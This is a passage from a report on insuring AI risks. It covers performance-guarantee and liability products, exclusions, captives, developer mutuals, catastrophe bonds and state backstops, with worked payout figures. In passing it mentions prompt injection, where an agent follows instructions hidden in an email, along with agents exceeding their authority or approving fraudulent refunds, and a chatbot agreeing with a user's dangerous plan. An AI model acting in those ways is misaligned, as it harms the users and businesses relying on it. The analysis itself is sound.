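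Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give the fullest version of this argument. They accept AI exclusions as a healthy correction, because exclusions end cover that insurers never priced. But they argue that an insurer that excludes AI stops learning about it and has no clear way back into the market. They also doubt that insurers can enter in the usual way, with small policies that grow as claims data build up. They say the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so claims data go out of date too quickly, and insurers must rely on tests of the current system for much of the information that past claims normally provide. They think one company's cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards and wording. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells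 one of the policies below. His co-authors include people at insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not all endorse every claim.

### Five products

The table describes five of these policies. The Armilla row is based on announcements by Armilla and its lead insurer, Chaucer, and the Munich Re row mostly on Munich Re's own documents. The AIUC row is based on Leung and colleagues, who used AIUC's public materials. The Testudo row draws on Ross (2026), who interviewed Testudo's chief executive, and the Cowbell row on Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

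| Policy | Insured event | Who carries the risk | Limit | Intended buyer | Main restrictions made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure (since 2018) | A model misses an agreed performance target or makes an agreed kind of error | Munich Re; Mosaic underwrites the version it sells | $50 million; 15 million euros or dollars through Mosaic | AI vendors, and firms that run their own models | Specified uses only; cover may pause if an underlying model gets worse |
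| Armilla (April 2025) | An AI system does not perform as intended and a third party claims | Lloyd's underwriters including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex | $25 million | AI scale-ups, large technology platforms, mid-sized and Fortune 1000 firms | In its package with Chaucer, cyber events go to a cyber policy |
| AIUC (July 2025) | An AI agent fails, for example by hallucinating, infringing copyright or leaking data | Insurers for which AIUC acts as agent | $50 million | Firms with AI agents | Linked to an audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 |
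| Testudo (January 2026) | A company's generative AI causes harm and a claim follows | Lloyd's-backed insurers | $9.25 million | Mid-sized firms that use generative AI | At launch, planned to turn away firms that develop generative AI |
| Cowbell (from 1 January 2027) | An "AI Incident", such as a tool exceeding its authority or giving unsafe output | Cowbell; no other insurer named | Not announced | Small and medium US firms that use AI agents | None announced |

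Testudo's limit is the least certain in the table because it comes from AgentInsured, an unsigned website. Munich Re gave the $50 million figure to the Wall Street Journal. The public descriptions give far more detail about cover than about exclusions, which a buyer may not see until the broker sends the draft policy.

Armilla's cover is broad on paper. Armilla (2026) calls it an "all-risks" policy that pays before the buyer's traditional policies, and lists financial loss from model errors, defamation, mistakes by AI agents, data leaks without a security breach, property damage, and the cost of defending investigations under AI laws. Armilla describes the trigger broadly too, as the failure of an AI system to perform as intended, but the insurer and the company could disagree about what was intended. For example, a chatbot built to be agreeable may have worked as designed when it agreed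 with a user's dangerous plan.

Chaucer sells a package that combines its own cyber and tech E&O policy with an Armilla policy. The cyber policy covers security breaches, ransomware and outages, and the Armilla policy covers losses from a model's behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred". Rules agreed in advance divide a loss that involves both. These rules matter when an attacker hides instructions in an email and an AI agent follows them, because the incident is partly an attack and partly a model failure. Chaucer writes the cyber policy and leads the insurers behind the Armilla policy, so it gains less from shifting a claim from one to the other.

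Cowbell's policy pays the buyer's own costs as well as claims by others. Insurance Journal lists the cost of investigating an incident, correcting bad output, money lost through manipulated payments, and usage charges when an agent gets stuck in a loop or a thief uses stolen credentials. The policy may also cover bodily injury that results from relying on AI output, a loss that general liability and E&O insurers each had grounds to refuse when a chatbot gave bad advice about medication. A small clinic using an AI agent could buy this policy, but the developer of the underlying model is outside Cowbell's market. National Law Review notes that Cowbell directs larger organisations to a separate cyber product, Prime One.

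Not every seller tests the system. Armilla includes an independent certification with each policy, and AIUC links its cover to an audit. But George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told Ross that it can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors", including who supplies the underlying model and what the buyer uses it for. Testudo also scans US lawsuits to see where liability is arising. So its prices depend mainly on what companies get sued for, while Munich Re's depend on how often a particular model is wrong.

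### How a performance policy pays

aiSure works differently from liability insurance. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it requires "no legal liability element", so nobody has to prove that the vendor was careless. In its most common form for vendors, an AI company promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short.

The parties first agree on the task and the conditions in which the model will work. Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications* explains that the guarantee does not apply if a customer uses the model outside those conditions. The parties then agree on a metric. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram of Mosaic gave examples that can all be checked later: a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price, 95% of factory defects detected, or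 98% of fraudulent transactions caught.

The insurer then reviews how the vendor collects and labels data, tests the model and retrains it, and uses past results to estimate how much the metric varies. It sets the threshold in light of that variation. During the measurement period the vendor logs the model's predictions and compares them with real outcomes. If the result is below the threshold, the payment depends on the size of the shortfall. Michael Berger, then the head of Munich Re's AI insurance team, presented this to Emerj as a safeguard against vendors exaggerating a failure. A simple formula would be:

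payment = (guaranteed rate − actual rate) × number of cases × agreed loss per case

The retention comes off this amount, and the policy limit caps it.

In an illustrative case, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch at least 98% of a bank's fraudulent payments each quarter. In one quarter the bank has 10,000 fraudulent payments averaging $500. The model catches 96.5% of them and misses 350, which is 150 more than the 200 it would have missed at 98%. The bank therefore receives 150 × $500 = $75,000. The vendor's policy has a $25,000 retention, so the vendor pays the first $25,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $50,000.

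Some policies pay from the first error instead, as Berger explained in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). Under such a policy, the loss in the same quarter would be $175,000 before the retention. Even a quarter at exactly 98% would produce a $100,000 loss, so the insurer would have to charge for errors it expects.

The cost depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the model has caught 98.6% of fraud on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and that quarterly results follow a bell curve. If the vendor guarantees 98%, which is two standard deviations below the average, the model would miss the target in about 2% of quarters, and the average payment would be roughly $130 a quarter. If the vendor guarantees 99%, the model would miss the target in about nine quarters out of ten, and the average payment would be about $20,600 a quarter.

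No insurer would offer the 98% guarantee for anything close to $130, because that estimate assumes that next year's fraud will resemble last year's. The quarter at 96.5% was seven standard deviations below the average, too far for bad luck to explain, so something in the data must have changed. Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) slides on AI insurance distinguish two such changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as when the bank starts serving a new country. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different, as when criminals learn to imitate ordinary shopping.

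Berger described two claims, without giving the clients' names or the amounts. The first arose by chance, when a fraud-detection model received more difficult cases than it had in training. The second arose because the data changed and the client's monitoring was slow to detect it, so the model made more wrong decisions than expected for a couple of months before the client restored it. Bertram also told The Royal Gazette that the product has claims experience behind it, but gave no details. These statements are the best public evidence that an AI performance policy has ever had to pay out, and both men spoke for companies that sell the product.

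Vendors buy this cover partly to win customers. According to Carrier Management, TWAICE's software estimates the health of electric-car batteries without manual tests, and the company offers manufacturers a guarantee of its accuracy backed by Munich Re. Emerj gives the example of a firm whose model sorts harmful posts for a social media platform. If the model underperforms, the platform needs more human moderators, and the guarantee pays for the extra work.

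Munich Re also covers companies that use their own models. Its *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. Munich Re pays if the model makes a mistake that "a human valuer would not have made". This test is harder to apply than a percentage, because the parties have to agree on how a competent valuer would have valued the same house.

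### Applying the method to generative AI

A fraud model's output is right or wrong, but many different answers from a chatbot may be acceptable. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, written when GPT-4 was new, treats this as the main difficulty. It adds that one model's skill varies greatly between tasks, so no single performance threshold can cover everything the model does.

Their solution is to narrow the insured activity to one specified task. The developer restricts the topics and format of the questions, and the parties define in advance what counts as a hallucination, false information or harmful content. They then test the system on a representative sample of inputs. This gives the generative model a measurable error rate, so the insurer can treat it much like the fraud model.

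The paper describes cover that pays for damage only if the model also underperforms on the agreed metric. If the agreed limit is one false answer in 100 and the model gives one in 125, a customer who suffers a serious loss from one of those answers would get nothing, because the model's error rate is within the limit. A policy that pays from the first error would cover the loss, at a higher price.

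For copyright and privacy claims, Munich Re suggests definitions narrower than the legal ones. The insurer can simulate many attacks on the model and use their success rate to estimate how often private data will leak. For copyright, it can measure how often the outputs resemble protected works. However, a court may apply a different standard of similarity. Discrimination cover has the same problem, and the paper concedes that a model's owner can lose a lawsuit even if the model meets an agreed fairness target.

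Another difficulty is that many insured products run on a foundation model that another company can change. Munich Re proposes pausing the cover when it expects or detects a significant drop in the model's performance, moving the threshold, or changing the price. The pause protects the insurer from a risk it did not assess, but removes cover when the buyer is most likely to need it.

### What narrows the cover

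The scheduled-model policies that Bloomberg Law describes can become outdated when the insured systems change. Suppose a retailer lists a customer-service assistant and declares that it answers questions about deliveries. In March the supplier replaces the underlying model. In April the retailer lets the assistant approve refunds, and in May the assistant refunds $2 million to fraudsters. The insurer can object that the retailer never listed this model or declared this use. The retailer needs wording that covers updated versions, or at least a few weeks to report a change.

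*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) proposes a stricter form of scheduling. Many models produce a score, and the user chooses the score above which the system acts. In medical screening, lowering this cut-off causes more false alarms but misses less disease. The paper's policy fixes the cut-off as a condition of cover. The insurer can also require a signed record of the settings, logs of each decision, and audits. The insurer caps payment per claim and for the year, and bases the premium on the average loss in the worst cases. Its preferred cut-off depends on which errors lead to lawsuits, so it will want a lower one if patients sue more often over missed disease than over false alarms. A general-purpose chatbot has no single cut-off, so an insurer would have to fix its permissions, instructions and filters instead.

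Some policies exclude "black-box" systems, meaning those whose decisions the buyer cannot explain. Taken literally, this wording could exclude every large language model. By contrast, Munich Re told Computer Weekly that its method of assessing and pricing risk "works for any black box model". An insurer that pays out based on a measured error rate only needs to know how often the model fails, but one that defends a discrimination suit may also need a witness who can explain why the model rejected the claimant.

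The definition of AI can also leave a gap in coverage. Bloomberg Law quotes one policy form that refers to systems with "human-defined objectives" and another that refers to systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An insurer might argue that the first leaves out an agent that set its own intermediate goals, and that the second leaves out a model that stays fixed after release. The buyer would answer that a person gave the agent its original task and that "may" does not mean "must". Munich Re avoids much of this dispute by defining AI as any statistical machine learning method based on data. A company wants a wide definition in a policy that covers AI and a narrow one in an exclusion.

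### What insurers publicly claim to cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, ranging from prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that redirect a model) to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items. The items were 14 AI products and endorsements, six ordinary kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. In 969 of the 1,430 pairings, about two-thirds, the item had nothing to do with the threat or the researchers found too little public evidence.

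Three people coded every pairing separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, choosing the more cautious code when doubt remained. They gave most weight to insurers' own pages and regulatory filings, and a single press report was not enough to move a pairing out of the "silent" category. But they coded a threat as covered, without seeing the policy, if a product page named it or a general phrase such as "AI Agent Failure" plausibly included it.

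Under these rules, AIUC's policy appears to cover 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla's 30, Testudo's 22 and Munich Re's aiSure only 12. AIUC would not necessarily pay more often than Munich Re, whose narrower promise is easier to enforce. The researchers counted 39 excluded threats under Berkley's absolute exclusion but only three under Verisk's forms, because they included only threats that Verisk's wording directly names. They expect Verisk's forms to exclude many more in practice.

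The researchers group the threats into four tiers:

- Several products claim to cover hallucination, copyright infringement, data leaks, model drift, data poisoning, evasion of a model's checks, and bias.
- Existing policies are mostly silent on other threats, such as employees using AI without permission or attackers running up a company's AI bill.
- Some insurers exclude threats that others insure. The researchers see this as a choice by those insurers, not proof that the threats are uninsurable.
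- Three threats fall outside ordinary private insurance, for different reasons. An agent whose set-up lets attackers steal data through planted instructions needs a safer design before it needs insurance. Deliberately exaggerating a company's use of AI is an old kind of dishonesty that liability policies have never covered. The failure of a foundation model that many insured firms share is the only new insurance problem of the three.

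The researchers warn that their study measures public promises, not paid claims. Those promises also do not match the harm recorded so far. In a companion paper, the researchers compared the same threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products were advertised as covering model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three were advertised as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift probably has no recorded incidents because companies don't report them. Berger's second claim was for a drift loss that his client had no reason to publicise.

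None of the insurers has published loss records for the AI products in the study. Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two years when the study appeared, and Munich Re, which has a much longer record, does not publish results for aiSure. There appears to be no public record of a paid claim, with a named policyholder and an amount, for any of the five policies in the table.

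### Proposals for better wording

The standard US exclusion doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that returns text and an agent that acts for hours. Trout and colleagues suggest, among other changes, that policies covering AI define the two separately. An insurer could then charge more to cover the agent, or limit its coverage.

Trout and colleagues also want policies to specify when multiple losses count as one. This is set by an aggregation clause, which determines how many limits and retentions apply. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the two plane strikes counted as one event or two. Counting losses is difficult with AI because a model's errors may happen months apart in different countries and still have the same cause. They want the contract to state, for example, whether similar hallucinations traceable to one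 bad dataset are a single loss.

They also propose that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of an upstream model provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses, so one failure could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. They recognise that the exclusion would be hard to apply. If an AI support agent invents a refund policy, the fault may lie with the foundation model or with the insured company's instructions, and without detailed logs nobody can tell which. Until deployers keep such logs, the exclusion only postpones the uncertainty until someone makes a claim.

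They ask Lloyd's Market Association and ISO to publish model wording, and regulators to set a date for ending silent AI cover. They also want insurers to report their AI cover separately each year, as US regulators already require for cyber insurance. These reports would give outsiders the figures on premiums and losses that they lack. One drawback of standard wording is that terms written for firms that use AI could become the starting point for insuring a frontier developer, whose risks are quite different.

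### How far this reaches a frontier developer

Most of these products are for companies that use other people's models. Cowbell's buyers are small, and Testudo planned at its launch to turn developers away. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, describes the Mosaic policy as protection for AI developers and vendors, but Mosaic has said it will not underwrite large language models such as ChatGPT. The "developers" it covers are presumably firms that sell products such as valuation tools or fraud detectors. Armilla names large technology platforms among its customers, so a frontier developer might qualify, although $25 million would be little cover for a company of that kind.

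Munich Re will consider any type of model, including generative AI, but its method is a poor fit for the claims that worry frontier developers most. It describes its AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses, in contrast to traditional policies against catastrophes. Wrongful-death suits, copyright class actions and cyberattacks carried out with a stolen model are all rare and large. Munich Re says its copyright policy protects AI providers against suits over output that is "substantially similar" to a protected work. Its description does not mention suits over training data, like the one Anthropic settled.

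A performance policy could cover some of the promises a developer makes to its business customers. Tech E&O policies commonly exclude liability that a company takes on by contract, and Armilla tells buyers to ask their brokers whether this leaves their guarantees to customers uninsured. aiSure insures such guarantees. Suppose a developer guarantees that its invoice-reading model will extract 97% of amounts correctly. An insurer could price this guarantee the same way as the fraud model's, because the task is narrow, someone can check each invoice, and the developer can keep the same version running for that customer. But the guarantee has to state the amount payable, so the method does not suit the uncapped indemnities that Anthropic disclosed to investors. Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to become a shrinking part of AI insurance.

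Policies sold to a developer's customers may add to the developer's exposure. An insurer that pays a customer's claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. If the customer's policy excludes failures of the upstream provider, the customer has to pursue the developer directly. In both cases the developer needs its own cover.

The nearest precedent for a large, tailored AI insurance programme is a facility for Uber's autonomous ride-hailing, which the broker Marsh and ibott, a syndicate of the Lloyd's insurer Apollo, announced in March 2026. Leung and colleagues include it among their 26 items. It shows that insurers will build cover around one company's AI when the activity is specific. But a robotaxi does one job, and insurers can compare it with long records of road accidents. A frontier developer's model does thousands of jobs, so the developer could insure some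 of them individually but would still need another way to pay for losses from the rest.

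## Keeping or pooling the largest risks: self-insurance, captives, mutuals and state backstops

Some brokers and researchers doubt that any private policy, however well worded, can cover a frontier developer's largest losses. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance sector lacks "enough capacity for (model) providers", according to Dey in *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*. Trout and colleagues are optimistic about insuring AI agents but think the worst AI disasters are close to uninsurable without the state. If they are right, a developer has to keep most of this risk, share it with competitors, sell it to investors or leave it to the government.

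### The cover that OpenAI and Anthropic have

The only public figure for a frontier developer's AI cover comes from unnamed sources. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, using Aon as its broker, had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower, but all its sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits against it. Dey, summarising the report for Reuters, wrote that the agency could not immediately verify it and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Aon did not immediately comment.

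Even if the $300 million figure is right, it could be one tower that pays for a single list of AI losses, or a total across several policies that would never all pay for the same claim. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the same report, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also hold conventional business insurance, and those policies may cover some AI claims without mentioning AI.

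No comparable figure for Anthropic is public. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement is five times OpenAI's highest reported cover, and Sellers reports that insurance did not pay all of it. A year before the stock-market filing, a person with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic was using some of its own funds for potential settlements. Neither source gives the insurers' share.

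### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

The insurance passages are more specific than that general habit would explain. According to National Law Review, Anthropic told investors that its existing cover might not be enough for liabilities from misuse by third parties, the models' own behaviour, or their use in high-risk settings. The company also said that war, terrorism and natural disasters could test its cover for lost business. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* also highlights the warning that the company's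 current insurance may not give "sufficient coverage".

The company's warning about the whole insurance industry concerns both "capacity" and "expertise". Pools, investors or governments can add capacity, meaning money, but more money does not provide the expertise to judge how likely the incident is. A mutual or government that took over the risk would still need that expertise to decide what to charge.

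The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*). The passages that lawyers and reporters have quoted contain no limits, premiums or names of insurers, so they show that Anthropic considers its cover inadequate but not how large that cover is.

OpenAI has published nothing similar. It filed for a listing in June 2026, but confidentially, as the title of CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* indicates. It had still not set a listing date in December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish report based on US press coverage.

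Lawyers for policyholders argue in Bloomberg Law that these warnings should not discourage other companies from buying insurance. They say insurance may be largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilisational scale, but most AI events could be severe without being catastrophic, such as an agent carrying out unauthorised transactions or a robot injuring workers. A developer can likewise buy what insurers will sell for severe losses and look elsewhere for cover against catastrophic ones.

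### Paying from the developer's own money

The simplest alternative is self-insurance, which means setting aside money for losses instead of buying cover. Two people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had considered doing this with investors' money. The company had raised nearly $60 billion at the time, although Liberal.gr notes that much of it depended on a planned corporate restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* compares that sum with the $300 million of cover, which is about 0.5% as large.

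Anthropic has even more cash. On 30 June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to S-1 figures quoted by the newsletter thezvi. The copyright settlement is about 1.1% of the $131.7 billion total. The company then raised another $81 billion in its November listing, according to NTV. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments.

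With that much money, a developer may reasonably question the value of a $300 million policy. Trout notes that large firms' insurance purchases look puzzling at first because shareholders who own shares in many companies already spread the risk themselves. A company that keeps the risk also avoids the higher premiums insurers charge when they are uncertain about it.

The main objection to self-insurance is that victims can collect only while the developer is solvent, and a catastrophe is the event most likely to make it insolvent. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to pay what it owes. Such a company also has less reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has.

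Much of Anthropic's cash is already committed. thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, and puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the lower figure, the June cash would cover two to three years of payments. OpenAI has less spare cash. NTV cites reports that it was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had collected only $11 billion of a $20 billion funding round.

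These commitments matter because suppliers could compete with victims for the developer's money in a bankruptcy. Suppose a disaster leaves a developer owing its victims $200 billion when it has $130 billion in cash and little else it can sell. If the victims were the only creditors, they would recover 65 cents on the dollar. But if cloud suppliers also claimed $150 billion for broken contracts, the victims would recover only about 37 cents on the dollar, or about $74 billion in total, because US bankruptcy law generally ranks accident victims and suppliers without collateral equally. A billion dollars of liability insurance is usually worth more to victims than a billion dollars on the developer's balance sheet, because the insurer's money goes towards their claims and not to the developer's other creditors.

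A defender of self-insurance can call the comparison unfair because nobody sells $200 billion of cover. For any loss up to tens of billions, a developer's own cash is a far larger source of payment than the policies it can actually buy. This is a good argument in the case of a copyright settlement, but a weaker one for a disaster that also stops sales and frightens off investors, because the developer would then need new money and be unable to raise it.

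### What a captive changes

A source told the Financial Times that OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurer it would own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for liabilities of the internet era, such as cyber and social media claims, according to Liberal.gr.

To set up a captive, a developer picks a jurisdiction that licenses them, such as Vermont or Bermuda, and contributes enough capital to satisfy the regulator. The captive writes a policy for the developer and charges a premium. It can then buy reinsurance for the part of the risk it does not want to keep. If a customer's contract requires a policy from an established commercial insurer, such an insurer can issue the policy for a fee and pass the risk to the captive.

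Suppose the captive has $500 million of capital and writes a $1 billion liability policy. It keeps the first $200 million of any loss and reinsures the rest. If the developer loses a $600 million lawsuit, the captive pays $200 million and the reinsurers pay $400 million, so the group loses $200 million plus what it paid for reinsurance. If no reinsurer will take the risk, the captive owes the full $600 million, and the parent has to provide the $100 million that the captive doesn't have. The group then loses $600 million, as it would have without a captive.

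A captive is useful mainly because it lets the developer deal directly with reinsurers, which sell mostly to insurers. But reinsurers also struggle to estimate the risk, and one that excludes AI from its other contracts has little reason to cover it for a captive.

The captive also separates the money from the rest of the business. A developer's board can decide to spend a reserve in the company's own accounts on computer chips, but a captive's regulator can stop the owner from withdrawing capital that the captive needs for claims. How far this protects victims depends on the policy. If the captive only reimburses the developer for sums the developer has already paid, it may owe nothing when a bankrupt developer can't pay its victims. Victims are safer if the captive has to pay them directly.

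Trout proposes that a law requiring developers to insure catastrophic risks should not accept "pure" captives, which insure only their owners. A pure captive without reinsurance puts no outsider's money at stake, so no outsider has a reason to examine the developer. Supporters could answer that a captive can start at once and that its claims record may later persuade reinsurers to join. A captive is therefore a useful first step for medium-sized losses, but the developer's shareholders still bear the largest ones.

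### Where private cover might end

Trout and colleagues suggest rough thresholds for who can pay. Insurers call an unlikely but severe loss catastrophic, starting at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. Catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. Beyond that are "societal-scale" risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack, for which the researchers think governments would have to supply most of the cover. Elsewhere they put such losses at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so it is unclear who would pay for a $60 billion loss.

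The table sets these thresholds beside actual sums. The amounts measure different things, so the table gives only a sense of scale.

| Amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $300 million, disputed | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | Dey |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement | Dey |
| About $13.5 billion | Private and industry money available after a US nuclear accident | Trout and colleagues |
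| Low tens of billions | Losses that would strain private insurance | Trout and colleagues |
| $131.7 billion | Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | thezvi |
| About $150 billion | Total US economic loss from the attacks of 11 September 2001, in 2026 dollars | Trout and colleagues |
| Over $10 trillion | Direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States, in 2026 dollars | Trout and colleagues |

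OpenAI's reported cover is at the bottom of the range that insurers call catastrophic, and the private market could in principle supply perhaps a hundred times as much. The gap is probably due more to insurers' doubts about AI than to a shortage of capital. At the other end of the table, a pandemic that someone started with a model's help could cost more than any developer or insurer owns.

Some experts think a loss of control over AI could cause human extinction. The researchers do not propose insuring against that, since nobody would be left to collect, but they suggest that covering smaller disasters with related causes might help to control the larger risk.

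### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer whose policyholders own it. Trout and colleagues propose a not-for-profit mutual through which frontier developers would insure each other against catastrophes. They think experienced insurers and reinsurers should help run it but cannot supply most of its money.

The proposed model for a developers' mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the owners of US nuclear power plants set up. NEIL is only a partial precedent because it mainly pays for damage to its members' own plants and for the cost of outages. A developers' mutual would have to pay claims by outsiders, which are harder to predict and slower to settle.

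The usual objection to pooling is that a handful of members cannot diversify much. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance in any year of causing a $10 billion loss, and that their accidents are independent. Each has an expected loss of $200 million a year. If each developer bears its own losses, its annual cost has a standard deviation of $1.4 billion. If the five share every loss equally, the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of members, so it falls to about $630 million each. An ordinary insurer with 5,000 such customers would reduce it to about $20 million per customer.

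Sharing also makes each member pay more often. Alone, a developer faces a 2% chance of paying $10 billion. In the pool, it faces about a 9.6% chance of paying at least $2 billion, usually because of another member's mistake. A rich and careful developer might prefer to stay out. And if one hidden flaw affects all five models, a possibility covered later under correlated losses, each member owes $10 billion, the same as it would without the pool.

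Supporters reply that a mutual can spread a loss over time even when it has too few members to spread it widely. A member's $2 billion share paid over ten years comes to $200 million a year, and victims need not wait if the mutual borrows against those future payments. Trout and colleagues also argue that members would agree on good practices, jointly pay for safety research that no company wants to fund alone, and put pressure on careless members, since one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all. As a way of raising money, though, a mutual makes most sense for losses that would cripple one developer but that several could repay together over a few years.

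Competition between developers makes a mutual harder to start. Members would have to let an insurer partly owned by their rivals inspect their unreleased models, so the mutual's staff would need to keep each member's information confidential from the others. Trout does not expect developers to form a mutual unprompted. His proposed law would require cover only for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude, and would encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual. He acknowledges critics' evidence that competing insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers. A single insurer would avoid this pressure, but developers unhappy with its price or rules could not switch to another.

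### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds move the risk to investors. An insurer, or a developer's captive, arranges for investors to pay, say, $500 million into a trust. The investors receive interest well above the normal rate. If the event described in the bond doesn't happen by the end of the term, they get their money back. If it does, the trust pays some or all of the $500 million to the insurer or captive to cover claims.

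Investors in a catastrophe bond put their money in a trust at the start, so the insurer doesn't have to worry that they will be unable to pay. This makes the bonds expensive, because an ordinary reinsurer can use the same capital to support many policies at once. If investors want an extra 10% a year for the risk, the insurer pays $50 million a year for $500 million of protection. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

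Some researchers like the bonds because they would put a market price on the risk. If investors accept an extra 10% a year on a bond that would lose all its value if the event happened, they think the chance of the event is at most about 10% a year, and probably well below that, since they want a profit for taking the risk. A developer's managers could not easily dismiss such a figure as an outsider's guess. Trout and colleagues are sceptical, because developers know far more about their models than investors do, and because someone still has to assess the risk before anyone can sell the bond.

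Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, whereas a major AI accident probably would. Technology companies account for much of the US market, and Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. An investor could lose money on an AI bond and on shares in the same week. The bond would also have to define the event that triggers a payout. Wind speed is easy to measure, but investors and insurers could argue for years about whether an AI model caused a blackout.

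### State backstops: the nuclear and terrorism precedents

With a backstop, a government agrees in advance to pay losses above a certain amount. The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for US nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe its three tiers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest, with Congress deciding how to pay.

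In a $20 billion nuclear accident, insurers would pay $0.5 billion, reactor owners $13 billion and the government the remaining $6.5 billion. In a $100 billion accident, insurers and reactor owners would together pay only 13.5% of the damage. The same scheme for AI would therefore leave the largest losses almost entirely to taxpayers unless developers agreed to contribute much more than reactor owners do. The nuclear industry can divide its $13 billion among the owners of dozens of reactors. To match that total, the three companies that dominate the supply of AI models to businesses would each have to pay more than $4 billion, a large sum but small compared with Anthropic's computing commitments.

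The middle tier is a kind of compulsory mutual. Trout and colleagues describe a similar idea called shared residual liability, in which the other developers pay what a bankrupt one still owes its victims. They also mention strict liability for certain catastrophes, so that victims need not prove carelessness, and exclusive liability, which directs all claims to one party. If that party were the developer, businesses that use its models would be safe from such claims and insurers would know which policy had to pay, but the developer would need more cover. Researchers disagree about punitive damages, which are hard to insure. Some would limit them, while the law professor Gabriel Weil would extend them to disasters that almost happened.

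The case for agreeing these arrangements before a disaster rests largely on what followed 11 September 2001. In 2026 dollars, the attacks cost about $14 billion in lives and $42 billion in property, or about $150 billion including lost economic activity. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies. Bank loans required cover that borrowers could no longer buy, so construction projects stopped, and airlines grounded their aircraft until the federal government stepped in. Private insurers returned after the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program promised federal money above a certain level of loss. Trout and colleagues fear a repeat with AI, in which a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost output. Insurers did suddenly withdraw cover after 2001, but the larger figure is speculative, and AIUC, where Trout works, would benefit from a bigger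 insurance market.

The usual objection to a backstop is that it subsidises risk, because a company that expects the government to pay for the worst outcome has less reason to avoid it. The terrorism programme supports this objection. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

They reply that an unofficial subsidy already exists, because everyone knows a government can hardly refuse to help after a disaster. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting a bailout "charity hazard". An official backstop would let the government set conditions on the help it already implicitly promises for free, such as premiums, security measures or the right to inspect. Trout and colleagues add that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how far a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private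 evaluator could produce.

They also point out that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income. That is weak evidence that the government charged the right price, since no US nuclear accident has yet used up even the private tier. A government setting premiums for AI catastrophes would have no claims history either, and the companies paying them would lobby for lower ones. The terrorism programme shows how easily a backstop can charge too little. The reply about charity hazard is still persuasive on its own point, because the realistic alternative to an official backstop is probably an improvised bailout on worse terms.

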